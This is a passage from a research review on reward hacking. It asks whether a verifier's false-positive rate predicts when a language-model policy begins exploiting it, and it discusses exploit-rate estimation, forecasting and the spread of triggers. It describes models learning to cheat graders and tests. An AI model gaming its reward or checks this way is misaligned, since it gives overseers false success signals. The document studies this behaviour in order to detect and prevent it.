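Selection error therefore shares the index's main weakness, because a rare but repeatable exploit barely changes either measure. The audit worked here partly because the researchers included padded explanations among the six kinds they prepared. Without them, it could have given the sufficiency verifier a much better score.

The gaps had the same signs on 14 real access-control policies, where the sufficiency verifier was again optimistic. But the untrained model already did well on these policies and learned nothing from most training steps, so these runs could not confirm the link to damage.

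### Early signs in the policy

EleutherAI estimated how likely the policy is to use an exploit, rather than how often the verifier makes mistakes. A rare exploit may not appear in any practical number of samples, so the researchers used importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and corrected for how unlikely it was to write that opening by itself.

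If y is the opening, p(y) is the chance that the model under study writes it and q(y) is the chance that the source of the openings does, then

estimated exploit rate = average of [1 if the attempt succeeds, otherwise 0] × p(y)/q(y)

If the source writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the model writes it once in a million, the opening has a weight of 0.0001. To get natural openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then collected the reasoning the copy produced.

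The estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint of GPT-OSS-20B, the method estimated a rate of three in a billion, while ordinary sampling found about three in 10,000. One reason is that most early exploits looked accidental, so openings designed to suggest cheating missed them. At an early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7 percent at a later one.

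The measurement's trend predicted hacking better than its level did. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would exceed 10 percent of responses. Exploits that later emerged had a higher slope than those that did not in 90 percent of comparisons at the earliest cutoff, and in all comparisons at the next. Directly measuring the probability of example exploits did no better than guessing. A long program can be written in many ways, so the probability of one version is a poor guide to the exploit's total probability.

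This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The 16 cases included six exploits that emerged and ten that did not, but eight of those ten came from a model trained on ordinary material. The method therefore mainly had to distinguish a model learning to cheat from one that wasn't. Training also used supervised examples of exploits rather than rewards from a verifier, so the result doesn't show when hacking would begin in reinforcement learning. Ordinary sampling was already finding some kinds of exploit by the early checkpoints used for the forecast, but the comparison did not include the trend in those counts.

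### No direct comparison of rate and onset

A search found no study that plots the onset of hacking against the measured false-positive rates of several verifiers. The survey by Gupta and Joshi, which covers 58 studies, mentions none. It also notes that no one has directly measured during reinforcement learning how much an audit of fixed responses underestimates the exploitable errors a policy will produce.

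The closest evidence comes from the simulated policies of Moya and colleagues. Across the three runs, correctness fell sooner when the initial hacked share was larger, so the order could have been predicted before training. But the researchers set this share themselves, and it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Changing only the rejected answers also changed the timing.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested real judges in four combinations of judge and subject. The combinations had the same ranking on two measures, the share of verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training and the share of new credits that were wrong during training. This is some evidence for using the error rate before training to compare how badly judges will be exploited. It doesn't help predict when hacking begins, because wrong credits were already common at the first measurement.

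Other comparisons suggest that the rate does not reliably predict hacking. In the arithmetic runs, the one-sided tolerance had a lower initial rate than the two-sided one, but the models trained with it ended up worse. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, two judges accepted meaningless answers at similar rates, yet the policy exploited only one of them. Wu and Tang changed when hacking returned without changing the grader. The rate can also depend on who measures it. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacker more than doubled the share of tasks found to be hackable.

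### What a low rate can guarantee

These results are easier to reconcile if the false-positive rate is treated as a sum over triggers. Suppose each accepted error has one trigger. If trigger i appears in a share hᵢ of rollouts as part of a wrong answer, and the verifier accepts it with probability aᵢ, then

f(1 − c) = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + h₃a₃ + …

where f is the false-positive rate and c is the honest pass rate. Onset depends on how fast the most successful trigger spreads, which the total doesn't reveal.

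For example, suppose a policy solves 20 percent of its attempts, each step has 256 rollouts, and the verifier always accepts each trigger. The last column uses the growth formula from the discussion of discovery, with each reward raising an exploit's frequency by 0.2 percent.

| False-positive rate | Source of the errors | Initial rewards per step for each trigger | Steps until one trigger is in half of rollouts |
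|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One trigger | 2.0 | 240 |
| 1% | 100 equally common triggers | 0.02 | 24,400 |
| 0.1% | One trigger | 0.2 | 2,440 |

The verifier with one trigger and a rate of 0.1 percent is hacked ten times sooner than the one with a hundred triggers and a rate of 1 percent. But if two verifiers each have only one trigger, the one with the higher rate is hacked sooner.

This suggests that the rate is more useful for limiting how soon hacking could begin than for predicting when it will. No trigger can initially earn more reward than all accepted errors combined. A very low rate therefore limits how quickly any exploit can start to spread, but a high rate doesn't mean one will spread soon, as the MBPP runs show.

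The ceiling holds only for the policy, prompts and tools used in the measurement. It is also less useful at a high learning rate, because each reward has a larger effect. Prime Intellect's word "Tuesday" began with about 0.2 rewards per step, like the trigger in the last row, and was in nearly half the stories by step 100. Learning the task may also make the habit more common, apart from any reward the habit itself earns. An audit of 300 independent wrong answers can't establish that the rate is much below 1 percent, and that limit is too high to rule out the 240-step case.

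### Frequency, payoff and reach

Lyu and colleagues' runs provide the most direct evidence for a predictor of onset, which is the exploit's initial frequency. They measured this as the number of rewards the exploit earned per step at the start. The measure reflects both the policy and the verifier, because it counts only exploits that the policy uses and the verifier accepts. But the researchers had added the exploits through fine-tuning, which made them common enough to count. An auditor would have no such count for an exploit they had neither seen nor imagined.

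Payoff affects how much each reward matters, and it depends on the task's difficulty and on what usually comes with the trigger. Conditional advantage helped separate plateaus from collapses in the arithmetic runs. In CHERRL, the odds ratio gave a suggestive ordering of when hacking began in six cases.

The number of tasks on which an exploit works also influences hacking. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, this number explained more of the growth in hacking than the false-positive rate did.

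However, counting the tasks on which the verifier accepts a wrong answer can give a misleading prediction. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept the starting policy fixed and changed only the prompts on which the verifier accepted a certain wrong string. The policy gave this string about equally often on every prompt. Because the prompts shared parameters, each rejection made the string less likely everywhere, so it was suppressed even when the verifier accepted it on half of the prompts. In the main experiment, the policy had learned to give wrong strings mostly where the verifier accepted them. For a string accepted on a quarter of prompts, about 68 percent of its probability was on those prompts, and suppression was weaker.

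An auditor therefore needs to know both where the policy makes mistakes and where the verifier accepts them. Li and colleagues suggest estimating this from Zhang's saved rollouts, but neither they nor Zhang has done so. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues measured how much hacking changed over a run, not when it began.

| Measurement | Best evidence about onset or growth | Main limitation |
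|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Explained 12% of the variance in growth for Li and colleagues | Adds up unrelated errors |
| Initial rewards per step | Roughly inverse to time to onset for Lyu and colleagues | Requires a known exploit that is common enough to count |
| Honest pass rate | Hacking returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited correct rollouts | Changes during training |
| Conditional advantage | Helped separate plateau from collapse for Egashira and colleagues | Requires correctness labels and did not date onset |
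| Reach across tasks | Explained 43% of the variance in growth for Li and colleagues | Untested in full-sized language models |

Even a good combination of these measurements could give only a probability, such as "a 30 percent chance of onset by step 200". Against one language-model judge, five of ten runs collapsed, although all ten used the same policy, settings and MATH problems.

A direct test would train the same policy against verifiers that vary independently in their total false-positive rate and the frequency of their most common trigger, with many random seeds and one stated criterion for onset. If the total rate matters by itself, verifiers with many scattered errors should be hacked sooner than verifiers with few, even when their most common trigger is equally frequent. The growth formula predicts almost no difference in this case.
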